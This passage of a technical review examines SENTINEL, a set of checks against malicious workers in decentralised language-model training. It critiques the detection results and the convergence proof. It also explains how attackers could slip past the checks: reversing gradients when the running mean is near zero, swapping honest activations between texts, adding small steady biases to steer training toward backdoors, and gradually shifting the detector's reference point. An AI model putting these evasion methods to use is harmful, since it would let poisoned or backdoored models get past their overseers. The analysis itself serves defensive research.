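The highest of these losses is 0.17 above that of the run without attackers, which makes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, about 19 per cent higher. This gap is far larger than the variation between random seeds. For the two attacks that Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.008.

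Without attackers, training the same model for 30,000 steps instead of 5,000 lowered the loss by 0.47. The gap of 0.17 is more than a third of that reduction. If each doubling of the steps lowers the loss by the same amount, closing the gap would take almost twice as many steps.

Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the impact of undetected attacks as "limited" in the main text and their deviation from normal training as "negligible" in the appendix. "Limited" is fair compared with attacks that raised the loss above 10, but a 19 per cent increase in perplexity is not negligible.

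On OpenWebText, when attackers reversed 1 per cent of the signs in their gradients, the checks seem to have flagged four of the 24 attackers and 29 honest workers, judging by the percentages. The four attackers lasted about 1,500 steps on average before being flagged. When attackers reversed 10 per cent of the signs, the checks seem to have flagged one attacker and 18 honest workers. In both cases, the final loss was slightly higher with the checks than without them.

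Reversing 1 per cent of the signs did more damage on all three datasets than reversing 30 per cent or all of them, which is hard to explain. Reversing a random 1 per cent should leave the gradient within about 12 degrees of the correct direction, while reversing 30 per cent should turn it by about 66 degrees. Complete reversals can cancel out, because a second attacker on the same path restores the correct sign for all earlier stages. That may explain why they did less damage, but not why reversing 1 per cent did so much. The paper gives no explanation, and the software may implement a different attack from the one the paper describes.

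### Detection does not follow harm

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude from a plot of F1 against validation loss, covering the runs on all three datasets, that strong attacks are more likely to be caught than weak ones. This holds for the most destructive attacks, but not for the milder ones. Without checks, sending zeros as gradients raised the loss on C4 to 3.94, and adding noise to activations raised it to 3.89. The checks caught all of the attackers that sent zeros and most of those that added noise. They caught none of the attackers that reversed 1 per cent of the signs in their gradients, although this attack did more damage than either of the other two.

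Attackers can also do lasting damage even when the F1 is high. When attackers sent "invisible noise" as gradients, the checks caught 75 to 79 per cent of them on C4, for an F1 of 86 to 88. The rest still left the loss at 3.94 to 3.97, so perplexity was 13 to 16 per cent higher than without attackers. The attackers that the checks caught had lasted 100 to 230 steps on average.

### Larger models and longer runs

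The next table shows the weakest results from the larger models, together with the 30,000-step runs on C4. Three eighths of the workers at each stage open to attack were malicious, except in the 30,000-step runs.

| Run | Attack | Recall | Loss with checks | Loss without attackers | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B parameters, 256 workers | Noise added to activations | 25.6% | 3.981 | not reported | – |
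| 1.2B parameters, 64 workers | Noise added to activations | 0% | 3.738 | 3.723 | 1.5% |
| 1.2B parameters, 64 workers | Noise added to gradients | 0% | 3.805 | 3.723 | 8.5% |
| 4B parameters, 176 workers | Mixed activation attacks | 68.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 | 4.7% |
| 0.25B parameters, 30,000 steps | Mixed attacks | 86.1% | 3.747 | 3.650 | 10.2% |
| 0.6B parameters, 30,000 steps | Mixed attacks | 86.4% | 3.357 | 3.347 | 1.0% |

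The run with 256 workers has no published baseline. The other seven runs with this setup had losses between 3.89 and 3.95, so noise in activations may have raised perplexity by up to about 10 per cent.

The checks caught gradient noise in the main model but missed it in the larger, 1.2-billion-parameter model. In the main model, the verifiers banned each attacker after one step, and without checks the loss rose to 10.81. In the larger model, they caught none of the attackers, but the loss rose by only 0.08. The noise was probably much weaker relative to the gradients in the larger model, but the paper does not give its strength in either run. Attacks with the same name may therefore differ greatly in strength.

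In the largest test, a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the checks missed nearly a third of the attackers, even though every attacker falsified activations, the kind of attack SENTINEL handled best in the main experiment. The damage was moderate, and precision was 94.9 per cent. The thresholds may have been too loose for this model, since Dolatabadi and colleagues calibrated them separately for several of the smaller setups. One run at this size isn't enough to separate the effects of tuning, model size and chance.

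None of these larger or longer experiments has a published result for a run with attackers and no checks, so they show how close the model came to normal training but not how much damage the checks prevented.

In the 30,000-step runs, half the workers at each stage open to attack were malicious, which exceeds the limit set in SENTINEL's threat model. But the test was milder than that proportion suggests, because attackers started one at a time and most were gone within a few steps. They rarely overlapped, so honest workers were usually a clear majority of those active.

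The median attacker in these runs lasted five steps, the minimum for a ban for repeated violations, but the averages ranged from 44 to 320 steps. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model on C4, the average was 264. If the checks caught 38 attackers there, as the percentages suggest, the half caught later must have lasted more than 500 steps on average.

In the long runs, losses on FineWeb and OpenWebText were 0.003 to 0.04 higher than in runs without attackers. The largest gap in the long runs, 0.097, came from the smaller model on C4.

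### Attackers that start together

In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, collusion means that attackers start at the same time. The checks remained effective when up to 60 per cent of the malicious workers started together. Above that level, the checks flagged many more honest workers.

The attackers in this experiment sent "invisible noise" as activations, an attack the checks had caught every time in the main experiment. Simultaneous sign changes in gradients might produce a different result. The experiment also did not test attackers who coordinate what they send. For example, several replicas could shift the running mean in the same direction.

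### The SWARM run

The most realistic test used 128 separate cloud machines, random routing and compressed messages. The checks caught 75 per cent of attackers when they used only gradient attacks and 66.7 per cent when the mix also included activation attacks, leaving the rest in the network.

Dolatabadi and colleagues say that the workers the checks missed used attacks too weak to disrupt training. They report the loss only as curves, which diverge without the checks but not with them. The curves show that the checks prevented a collapse, but they do not rule out a smaller drop in quality. In the main experiment, for example, sign-changed gradients raised perplexity by up to 19 per cent without making training diverge.

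The attackers also had little time to do damage, at most 1,500 steps after the honest start.

### What the attack list leaves out

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed both the checks and the attacks, which is normal for a first paper on a problem. In the main experiment, F1 on C4 was above 85 for 20 of the 24 attack variants, counting three strengths of "invisible noise" separately. This doesn't mean the checks would catch five sixths of all possible attacks, because the variants are not a random sample of what an attacker could send. With the same checks, the proportion would rise if the list included ten more constant values and fall if it included ten more ways to change gradient signs.

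An attacker also needs only one method that works. The mixed-attack experiments assign methods at random, so they estimate how the checks perform against attackers who don't know which methods work. An attacker who had read the paper could choose to reverse the signs of gradients.

Seven of the twelve activation attacks are similar in that they discard the current batch and send something unrelated, such as zeros, random numbers or old activations. Without checks, these seven raised the loss to between 7.7 and 11.8, while the other five, which keep much of the original message, raised it to 4.7 at most. So when SENTINEL stops the most damaging activation attacks, it is mainly catching messages that contain nothing useful about the current text.

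"Invisible noise" belongs to the first group despite its name. The attacker computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the correct values and sends

μ + z × σ × ε

where ε is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For the 99 per cent version, z has a magnitude of about 2.3. The message therefore consists of random numbers with more than twice the usual spread, and a simple norm check could catch it if the mean is close to zero. ALIE, the attack on data-parallel training that inspired it, instead shifts values consistently by an amount small enough to hide in the normal variation. SENTINEL's version is not a small change to a correct message, so catching it says little about whether the checks would catch one.

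### What the loss figures measure

Late attackers had little chance to do harm in the main experiment. Dolatabadi and colleagues plot one run in which one worker started attacking at step 1,600 and another at step 4,411. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell linearly to zero by step 5,000. If the fall began at step 1,000, as the published settings suggest, the rate was about 15 per cent of its peak when the second worker started. If all the attackers had reversed gradient signs from step 1,000, the final loss would probably have been higher than 3.99.

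The losses measured without checks may also exaggerate the lasting damage from activation attacks. When attackers sent zeros, the loss was 11.761 on all three datasets. A Llama layer that receives only zeros outputs only zeros, so the last stage assigns every token the same probability, whatever the weights are. The matching losses suggest that the validation texts also passed through the attackers.

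If attackers also corrupt activations during validation, the losses from activation attacks show how the model performs with the attackers still in the pipeline. The weights might perform better once the organiser removes the attackers. Validation has no backward pass, so gradient attacks cannot interfere with it, and their losses reflect only damage to the weights. This difference weakens the paper's comparison between the two kinds of attack. Part of the loss from undetected activation noise may also come from noise during validation.

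An attack can harm a model without raising its validation loss much. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in a model by controlling one pipeline stage, and the model's validation loss barely changed. They did not test the attack against SENTINEL, but the SENTINEL paper lists backdoors as a remaining threat.

### Replications and rival methods

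No independent group appears to have repeated SENTINEL's experiments since Pluralis Research published them in March 2026. Recent work on verifying training has mostly taken other approaches. *ReplayAudit* (2026), for example, audits outsourced fine-tuning by recomputing selected parts of it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a cryptographic proof to certify a finished model's loss on chosen texts without revealing its weights. The computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, because the proof covers only the finished model. Such a proof could confirm that a model has a loss of 3.99, but not that it would have reached 3.82 without attackers.

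An earlier paper, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), proposes a closer alternative to SENTINEL called CLASP, which judges workers by the losses of the batches they process rather than by the contents of their messages. A coordinator records each batch's loss and the workers that processed it, then flags a worker if its batches tend to have higher losses than the rest.

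CLASP could in principle detect noise that is too weak for SENTINEL's distance measures to detect. Suppose individual batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 and an attacker raises the loss of its own batches by 0.05. After 256 batches, the standard error of the attacker's average loss is 0.2/√256 = 0.0125, so the increase is four times the standard error. In the SWARM run, each worker would handle about 16 small batches per weight update, so the coordinator would have enough data after about 16 updates.

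CLASP's published results come from a toy model that draws losses from a normal distribution and trains no neural network. The method also needs batches to take varied routes. In a fixed grid, all the workers in a column process the same batches, so the coordinator could identify the column but not the attacker.

CLASP would also miss the sign-changed gradients that SENTINEL missed. A false gradient doesn't change the loss of its own batch. It corrupts the weights, which all replicas of a stage share, so it later raises the loss just as much for batches that never passed through the attacker.

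## Does passing the checks limit how wrong a message can be?

A message is typical if it looks like those honest workers send, and correct if it is what the sender's stage should output for that particular input. Correct messages are usually typical, but incorrect ones can be too. SENTINEL's distances and thresholds test only whether a message is typical. Dolatabadi and colleagues nevertheless argue, with a proof and experiments, that a message that passes can do little harm.

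### Swapping honest answers

Suppose a worker receives a batch of 12 texts, computes their activations correctly and then sends them on in a different order. The next stage might get the activation for a recipe where it should get the one for a court judgment. The message contains the same numbers as the correct one, so its norm, the norms of its tokens and its sliced Wasserstein distance are unchanged. The other three distances change slightly, because the running mean has separate entries for each place in the batch. But if texts arrive in random order, honest workers are as likely to send the reordered message as the correct one, so any threshold on these distances would flag honest workers as often as it caught this one.

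Tracking past messages doesn't help detect reordered activations either. In data-parallel training, *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that small consistent shifts like ALIE's are statistically indistinguishable from honest gradients in any single step, but that a coordinator that tracks past steps can eventually detect the bias. Reordered activations have no such bias, because over many steps they have the same distribution as honest ones.

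A message that passes the checks can still cause a large error. Suppose a stage sends activations for a recipe when the training text is a court judgment. The later stages would continue the recipe, and the last stage would compare their predictions with the judgment. When attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, which also belonged to the wrong texts, the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.68 with no checks in place.

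SENTINEL caught most attackers that sent old messages, and Dolatabadi and colleagues report high detection rates even for gradients with very short delays. These results seem to contradict the argument, but the delayed gradients may not have been typical. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the verifiers took only one step to ban workers that sent gradients from 100 steps earlier. A ban that fast requires a distance of about 100 times the threshold, so those gradients must have been much larger than current ones. None of the published experiments used genuine, up-to-date messages that were assigned to the wrong text.

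### What would expose a swap

The receiver can detect the swap only if it has information about the particular texts. The sender's input and weights are enough, because the receiver can then recompute the message. A second worker that processes the same batch would also reveal the error.

CLASP relies on the batch's loss, which is a weaker signal. A swapped activation would probably raise the loss, but a single high loss does not show which worker on the route was responsible.

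A verifier could also compare each stage's output with its input. In SENTINEL's main model, each stage is one layer. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, as in the earlier example, an honest worker at stage 10 returns a vector at distance 1 from its input. If the worker instead returns the vector for a different text, the distance is √(9 + 10), or about 4.4, which a verifier would easily notice.

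An attacker who knows about this comparison can take the correct input and add stage 10's contribution for a different text. The difference is then 1, as it should be, but the error falls from √20 (about 4.5) to √2 (about 1.4). Knowing the input rules out most of the error in this example, leaving only the part that the verifier cannot predict without running the layer.

### How far the acceptance region reaches

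SENTINEL accepts any array whose four distances from the running mean are within their normal ranges. These limits barely constrain a message of 12.6 million entries. Even if the verifier required an exact value for each distance, an attacker could still vary the message in almost as many independent directions as it has entries.

Harm depends on how far the region extends from the correct message and how strongly the loss or the weights respond to errors in those directions, which this count of dimensions does not measure. A region containing every message within a millionth of the correct one would also have 12.6 million dimensions, yet it would be harmless. If the region instead contained only the correct message and its exact reversal, it would have zero dimensions but still let an attacker reverse every message.

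The mean absolute difference limits the error. The correct message and the accepted one each lie within a known distance of the running mean, so they can't be further apart than the sum of those distances. Suppose an honest message's entries are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the running mean is zero. The honest message is then about 0.80 from the running mean. With SENTINEL's minimum width of 15 per cent for activations, the verifier accepts distances between 0.68 and 0.92, so an accepted message can be at most 0.80 + 0.92 = 1.72 from the correct one.

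Replacing every text with an unrelated one produces an error of only 1.13 by the same measure, and reversing every sign produces 1.60. Passing this check therefore limits how wrong a message can be, but the limit is too loose to rule out either. Tightening the threshold hardly lowers the limit. It would still be 1.60 if the verifier accepted only messages at exactly 0.80, because most of it comes from the normal variation between texts.

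### Why reversed gradients can pass

The same geometry supports the earlier explanation for the sign changes that SENTINEL missed, namely that honest gradients average close to zero. If g is the correct gradient and m is the running mean, the squared distances from m before and after a reversal are

‖g − m‖² = ‖g‖² − 2 g·m + ‖m‖²

‖−g − m‖² = ‖g‖² + 2 g·m + ‖m‖²

Reversing a gradient g changes its squared distance from the running mean m by 4 g·m. If g is (1, 2) and m is (1, 1), the squared distance rises from 1 to 13. If m is (0.1, 0), it rises only from 4.81 to 5.21. If m is zero or at right angles to g, the distance does not change.

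When an attacker reverses only some of the signs, the squared distance changes by four times those entries' contribution to the dot product. This change is also close to zero if m is close to zero, so the same explanation applies to the attacks that reversed 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the signs.

Reversing a gradient changes SENTINEL's standardised distance from 2(1 − r) to 2(1 + r), where r is the correlation between g and m. The minimum width for gradients is 5 per cent of the median distance, so a typical gradient can be reversed without detection if r is below about 0.024. In a simple model with independent gradients, SENTINEL's decay rate of 0.8 and eight replicas, r is this low when the average gradient at each coordinate is less than about 5 per cent of its usual size. That is plausible because each coordinate's average combines different words from many texts.

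When the running mean is close to zero, the share of flipped signs and the sliced Wasserstein distance also don't detect a reversed gradient, and the mean absolute difference becomes the mean size of the entries. The comparison with an expected gradient then in effect checks only size and spread.

Dolatabadi and colleagues don't offer this explanation. They also don't publish the correlation between honest gradients and their running mean, which would test it. SENTINEL's success against reversed activations is consistent with the explanation if many activation coordinates have averages far from zero.

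### SENTINEL's convergence argument

Dolatabadi and colleagues try to prove that undetected attackers can only slightly disturb training. The proof depends on Lipschitz constants. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount.

The table summarises the argument for a stage where a share γ of the workers is malicious. Here ε is the largest change an attacker makes to a message, τ is the detection threshold, L is the Lipschitz constant of the distance measure, and G is an amplification factor for errors that pass through later stages.

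| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| Lemma E.1 | The attackers move the running mean by at most γε. |
| Lemma E.2 | They change a distance by at most L(1 + γ)ε, so they pass if ε is no more than τ/(L(1 + γ)). |
| Lemma E.3 | A stage's parameter gradient is at most a fixed multiple of the activation gradients it receives. |
| Lemma E.4 | The attackers change their stage's parameter gradient by at most γGε. |
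| Theorem E.5 | If the parameter gradients are wrong by at most ζ, training reaches a region where the true gradient is small on average. |
| Theorem E.6 | Undetected attackers can make ζ at most γGτ/(L(1 + γ)), so a lower threshold gives a smaller region. |

The first lemma is sound under its assumptions. If two of eight workers each shift a coordinate by 1, the average shifts by 0.25, and the running mean cannot shift by more than that. The lemma assumes that the honest workers' messages are unaffected, so it does not cover false inputs from earlier stages.

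### Small changes pass, but so can large ones

Lemma E.2 shows that a worker remains undetected if its change is small enough. The central error is in the text that follows, where Dolatabadi and colleagues write that a worker can remain undetected "only if" its change is that small. The lemma doesn't show this, and Theorem E.6 relies on it.

The lemma does not imply that passing the checks limits how wrong a message can be. Suppose the running mean is (0, 0), the correct message is (3, 4), and the verifier accepts any message whose distance from the running mean is between 4.5 and 5.5. The correct message is 5 from the mean, so any change smaller than 0.5 passes. But the message (−3, −4) is also 5 from the mean, so it passes too, even though it is 10 away from the correct message.

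The same gap appears at the size of SENTINEL's messages. In the earlier example with normally distributed entries, the norm of a whole message is about 3,547. For the mean absolute difference, with a fence of 15 per cent and a quarter of workers malicious, Lemma E.2 gives a limit of about 340. Read correctly, the lemma means that any change with a norm up to 340 will pass that check. Theorem E.6 uses 340 as the largest change that can pass, although replacing all the texts changes the message by about 5,000 and reversing every sign changes it by about 7,100.

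Varying the Lipschitz constant L also shows that the formula isn't a valid bound on undetected damage. A Lipschitz constant is only an upper limit, so any function with a constant of 1 also satisfies the definition with a constant of 100. Using 100 instead of 1 in the formula would reduce the claimed damage a hundredfold without changing the detector. This undermines Dolatabadi and colleagues' conclusion that attackers can do less undetected damage when the distance measure has a larger Lipschitz constant.

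Theorem E.6 needs the opposite kind of bound, one guaranteeing that a large change to a message changes its distance by at least some minimum amount. The paper does not give such a bound, and none can hold for every change when the distances reduce 12.6 million entries to four numbers, because many very different messages must then produce the same four numbers.

Even the upper limit in Lemma E.2 does not apply to the share of flipped signs, one of the four distances, because that share has no Lipschitz constant. The share jumps by one part in 12.6 million whether an entry moves from 0.001 to −0.001 or from a billionth to minus a billionth. The ratio of the jump to the change in the entry can therefore be arbitrarily large.

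### How errors grow in later stages

Lemmas E.3 and E.4 assume that each stage has a Lipschitz constant, a fixed limit on how much it can enlarge a change in its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that standard attention has no such limit over all inputs. The most it can enlarge a change grows with the length of the text and the size of the input. The assumption can still hold over a restricted range of inputs. Llama models normalise the input to attention, which keeps its size bounded, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, has a Lipschitz constant.

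However, that constant may be very large. Normalisation divides a vector by its size, with a small number added to avoid division by zero. If that number is 0.00001, a typical choice, the normalisation used in Llama can enlarge tiny changes near the zero vector by a factor of about 316. The constants also depend on the weights, so the organiser would have to ensure that the constants stay bounded throughout training.

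The amplification factor G is the product of the constants of all later stages. If each stage enlarges an error by at most a factor of 1.1, then 12 stages enlarge it by at most a factor of about 3.1. At 1.5 per stage, that factor is about 130. The bound in Theorem E.5 contains the square of the gradient error, so the corresponding factors are about 10 and 17,000.

These factors are worst-case limits, and actual errors may grow much less. But residual connections make it difficult to keep the limits low. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer by adding the constants of functions that are summed and multiplying the constants of functions applied in sequence. If a layer has a constant of 1 and adds its output to its input, the combined constant is at most 2, so the limit for 12 such layers is 2^12, or 4,096.

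*LipsFormer* (2023), which proposes an image model with controlled Lipschitz constants, avoids this growth by multiplying each layer's contribution by a small factor. If that factor is one divided by the number of layers, the limit for the same 12 layers is about 2.7. Dolatabadi and colleagues neither constrain their models this way nor estimate the constants, so their bound gives no figure to compare with the measured losses.

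Lemma E.4 also uses the wrong derivatives for activation attacks. It multiplies the first derivatives of later stages to find how a false activation changes the returned gradient, but that change depends on second derivatives.

In the three-stage example, if stage 2 sends 3.1 instead of 3, the final prediction rises from 12 to 12.4, and the gradient that stage 3 returns rises from 8 to 9.6. Stage 2 multiplies this gradient by its own input of 6, so its parameter gradient rises from 48 to 57.6, an increase of 9.6. Lemma E.4 would limit the increase to 6 × 4 × 0.1 = 2.4. The lemma explicitly assumes that the gradient changes only through the first derivatives, and that assumption fails here.

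First derivatives are the right way to analyze gradient attacks. The backward pass multiplies an incoming gradient g by derivatives that the forward pass already fixed, so doubling the error in g doubles the resulting error in every earlier stage.

The proof also leaves out some of the error. Lemma E.4 covers only the parameter gradient of the attacker's own stage, but Theorem E.5 needs a bound for the whole model. In the example, the false activation raises stage 3's parameter gradient from 6 to about 7.4. With attackers at 13 stages, the total error would have to include the effects of each of them on all the others.

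### The training theorem

Theorem E.5 does not depend on where the errors in the parameter gradients come from. It considers gradient descent with momentum, which updates the weights with a running mean of recent parameter gradients. Its conclusion is

average of ‖∇L‖² over T steps ≤ (L₀ − L\*)/(αT) + (C₂ζ² + Dσ²)/α

Here ∇L is the true parameter gradient, L₀ is the initial loss and L\* is a lower bound on the loss. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains because it comes from the attackers' error ζ and the variance σ² between random batches. The constants α, C₂ and D depend on the learning rate, the momentum and some free parameters in the proof.

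This is a familiar and reasonable type of result, but the published version does not cover ordinary momentum settings. It requires α to be positive and the constant C₁ to be negative. At a momentum of 0.9, the free parameter ε₁ would have to be above 2.25 to meet the first condition and below 1.06 to meet the second, which is impossible. With all terms included, the two conditions are compatible only when momentum is below about 0.45. One term in C₂ also has a minus sign where the preceding steps give a plus, which understates the effect of ζ.

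Both problems look fixable, since other analyses of momentum do not have this restriction. Dolatabadi and colleagues check their formula by setting both the momentum and the attackers' error to zero, which gives the standard result for ordinary gradient descent. This does not test how the formula handles momentum or the attackers' error, which are the parts in doubt.

The theory also differs from the experiments. It assumes a fixed threshold, a simplification Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge, while SENTINEL adjusts its thresholds at every step. The experiments also used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, so a result for momentum does not automatically apply.

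### What a small gradient leaves open

Even a corrected theorem would guarantee little about the quality of the model. A stationary point is a set of weights at which the gradient is zero, and the loss there may be much higher than the best achievable loss. A small gradient also does not guarantee that a stationary point is nearby. For example, the slope of the loss e^(−w) approaches zero as w increases, but no stationary point exists.

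The theorem's formula bounds the average gradient during training. According to the informal explanation, undetected attackers can move the final solution away from the optimal one only by an amount proportional to the threshold. That goes further than the formula, which does not involve the optimal solution or any distance between sets of weights.

Two models can also have equally small gradients on ordinary text and behave differently on a rare phrase. For example, Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor that does this, which Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* summarises. SENTINEL does not aim to stop backdoors, but because they are possible, a proof of convergence would not show that an attacker had left the model's behaviour unchanged.

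### The honest-majority lemma

SENTINEL also relies on fewer than half of the workers at each stage being malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a separate lemma about how often random assignment of workers to stages achieves this. With p stages, d replicas per stage and an accepted failure probability of δ, the lemma allows at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/δ))

malicious workers in total. For 16 stages with eight replicas each and a failure probability of 5 per cent, this is 64 − 76.9 = −12.9. The permitted number is negative, so the lemma gives no guarantee for the layout used in the main experiment, even with no attackers at all.

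The proof is valid, but it estimates the probability of a bad assignment with Hoeffding's inequality, which is too crude for such small groups. An exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 11 malicious workers out of 128, or 9 per cent. If a quarter of the workers were malicious, random assignment would leave at least one stage without an honest majority about 86 per cent of the time. The experiments avoided this by placing the same number of attackers at every stage open to attack.

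With 16 stages, the lemma permits one attacker only if each stage has at least 12 replicas, and it permits a quarter of the workers to be malicious at about 47 replicas per stage. These figures apply only if the organiser assigns workers to stages at random. If workers could choose their own stage, a small group could form a majority at one of them.

### What a repaired theorem would need

The first requirement is a valid limit on the error of an accepted message. For the mean absolute difference, adding the accepted message's and the honest message's distances from the running mean gives such a limit, but it depends on how much honest messages vary as well as on the threshold. A theorem based on this limit could not guarantee that damage disappears as the threshold approaches zero. It would also have to convert mean absolute error into the Euclidean error that the later lemmas use. The mean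 absolute error can be small even when a few entries, such as those with massive activations, have large errors.

The proof would then need second derivatives for activation attacks, the combined error from all stages, and an analysis of AdamW with moving thresholds. It would also have to account for the harm from rejecting honest messages.

Work on data-parallel training suggests a further condition. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) explains that purely statistical defences need the variation between honest gradients to be limited relative to the gradient's size. Otherwise, correct gradients may be indistinguishable from noise. The condition is meant to keep the expected combined gradient within 90 degrees of the true one, so that each step still tends to reduce the loss. In the paper's measurements, the gradients varied too much for the guarantee of Multi-Krum,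 a version of Krum, to hold, even at the largest batch size tested, 256.

A pipeline would need a stronger version of this condition, because errors at successive stages combine. Suppose a quarter of the workers at each of 13 stages reverse every gradient, and batches take random routes. After one stage, the average gradient still points in the right direction but has half its proper strength, because each reversed gradient cancels one of every three correct ones. After 13 stages, the direction is still right but only 1/8,192 of the strength remains, which normal variation between batches could easily hide. A repaired theorem would therefore have to limit how much the average gradient shrinks over the whole route, as well as ensure that it points the right way at each stage.

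A reference point that depends on the current text would reduce the first problem, because less unexplained variation would remain around it. Subtracting a layer's input from its output partly does this. Recomputation does it completely, but requires the extra computation that the checks were meant to avoid.

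## Can small perturbations inside the normal range steer training?

Steering means moving a model towards a behaviour that the attacker has chosen, such as answering harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a certain word. This requires pushing the weights in a particular direction, whereas any direction that raises the loss will disrupt training. An attacker who is steering also usually wants the loss to stay normal. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which introduced the ALIE attack, points out that an organiser who sees training fail can block groups of workers and watch what happens. Steering may not cause a visible failure that would prompt the organiser to do this.

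The messages that honest stages send vary with the text, so every check has to accept a range of values. An attacker trying to steer training could keep its messages inside that range while shifting them in the same direction at every step.

### How a small bias accumulates

Suppose an honest worker's contribution moves the weights in the attacker's chosen direction by an amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds 0.05 to this amount at every step. One message gives almost no evidence of the attack, even to a receiver who knows the direction, because about 96 per cent of honest values are more than 0.05 away from zero.

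Over many steps, the bias grows faster than the noise. After n steps, the added amounts total 0.05n, while the random parts partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √n. After 100 steps, the bias is 5 and the noise is 10. After 400 steps, both are 20, and after 1,600, the bias is 80 and the noise is 40.

This calculation assumes that honest variation is independent from step to step, that all steps have the same size, and that the attacker's direction stays useful as the weights change. It also covers only one worker. If one of eight replicas attacks and the stage averages their contributions, the bias shrinks to an eighth but the noise only to 1/√8, so the accumulated bias takes 3,200 steps to match the accumulated noise. With two attackers, it takes 800 steps. Even when the deliberate movement is as large as the random movement, that doesn't prove that the model behaves differently.

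The loss also limits how far a steady bias in the gradient can move a weight. Suppose the loss rises by ½μw² when a weight is a distance w from its best value, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. A bias of 0.05 then moves the weight until the loss's own gradient, μw, cancels it, at a distance of 0.05/μ. If μ is 0.1, the weight stops at 0.5. If μ is 0.001, it stops at 50, and the first 5 of that raises the loss by only 0.0125. Steering is therefore easiest in directions that hardly affect the ordinary loss. A backdoor may well lie in such a direction, because its trigger rarely or never appears in ordinary text.

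### Backdoors in data-parallel training

The oldest evidence comes from data-parallel training. Baruch and colleagues trained image classifiers with 51 workers, 12 of them malicious. The malicious workers tried to make the model assign a fixed label to any image with a bright square in one corner. They kept every weight they submitted within 0.2 standard deviations of its estimated average across workers.

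The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where the model reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. For each weight, Trimmed Mean averages only the values closest to the median.

| How the coordinator combined the weights | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images with the square that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed Mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
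| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The three robust rules did worse than plain averaging, which diluted a shift of 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.05. But plain averaging also failed in a run on handwritten digits with larger changes, where it let through a backdoor that worked on every image with the square.

Under the robust rules, ordinary accuracy also fell by between 4 and 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by less than one point on the digits. An organiser might notice the larger drop, but Baruch and colleagues argue that someone training a model for a new task wouldn't know what accuracy to expect.

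These results don't carry over directly to pipelines, because a data-parallel worker submits a value for every weight in the model, whereas a pipeline worker influences other stages only through the activations and gradients it sends them. The weakness that the attack exploited does carry over. All three robust rules checked each round separately, so they could not detect that the same workers were shifting their values in the same direction every round.

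### Why a pooled history is not enough

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a theorem about this weakness in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. If a method's result would be the same when workers swapped names in every round, then on some training problems its error stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ is again the curvature of the loss.

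The number of attackers the theorem requires grows slowly with the length of the run. For 5,000 rounds it is about 38, far more than the eight workers at each stage of SENTINEL's main model. The theorem therefore helps explain what goes wrong, but it doesn't prove anything about SENTINEL.

SENTINEL's running mean pools values from all the replicas of a stage, so it doesn't depend on which worker sent which values. The only history kept for each worker is its violation count, which never increases if the worker stays within the thresholds. The verifier therefore has no record that a particular worker has been shifting its outputs in one direction for a thousand steps.

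Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each data-parallel worker send a running mean of its own gradients. With a decay rate of 0.99, this reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 1 to about 0.07 but leaves a constant bias of 0.05 unchanged. The coordinator then applies centred clipping, which limits how far any submission can be from the previous round's combined result. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, training with both measures performed nearly as well under the ALIE attack as training without attackers.

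Attackers adapted to this defence too. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned ALIE and a related attack to get past centred clipping. The new versions use the combined momentum, which the coordinator sends to all workers and then uses as the reference point for checking their submissions.

### How far attackers can move the reference point

A patient attacker might also shift the verifier's normal range. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that accepts a data point if it lies within a fixed radius of a running mean, then uses accepted points to update the mean. One of their update rules is equivalent to an EMA, with a memory of n points corresponding to a decay rate of 1 − 1/n. SENTINEL's decay rate of 0.9 for activations corresponds to a memory of 10 points.

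The table shows how far, in radii, an attacker can move the mean. The first two limits apply when the attacker supplies every new point, and i is the number of those points.

| Conditions | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| The detector remembers all points, starting with n honest ones | ln(1 + i/n) |
| The detector has a fixed memory of n | i/n |
| Fixed memory, and the attacker supplies a share ν of the points | ν/(1 − ν) on average |

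With a memory of 10, an attacker who supplies every point needs 30 points to move the mean by three radii. If the detector started with 10 points and never forgot any, the attacker would need at least 191. Forgetting lets the mean adapt to honest changes, but it also lets an attacker move the mean with fewer points.

If the attacker controls only a limited share of the points, the shift in the mean is bounded. With a quarter of the points, the attacker can move the mean by at most a third of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. With three eighths, the limit is 0.6 of a radius, and with half it is one radius. A longer memory delays the shift but does not reduce its final size. At a decay rate of 0.9, an attacker with a quarter of the points reaches 90 per cent of the limit in about 30 updates.

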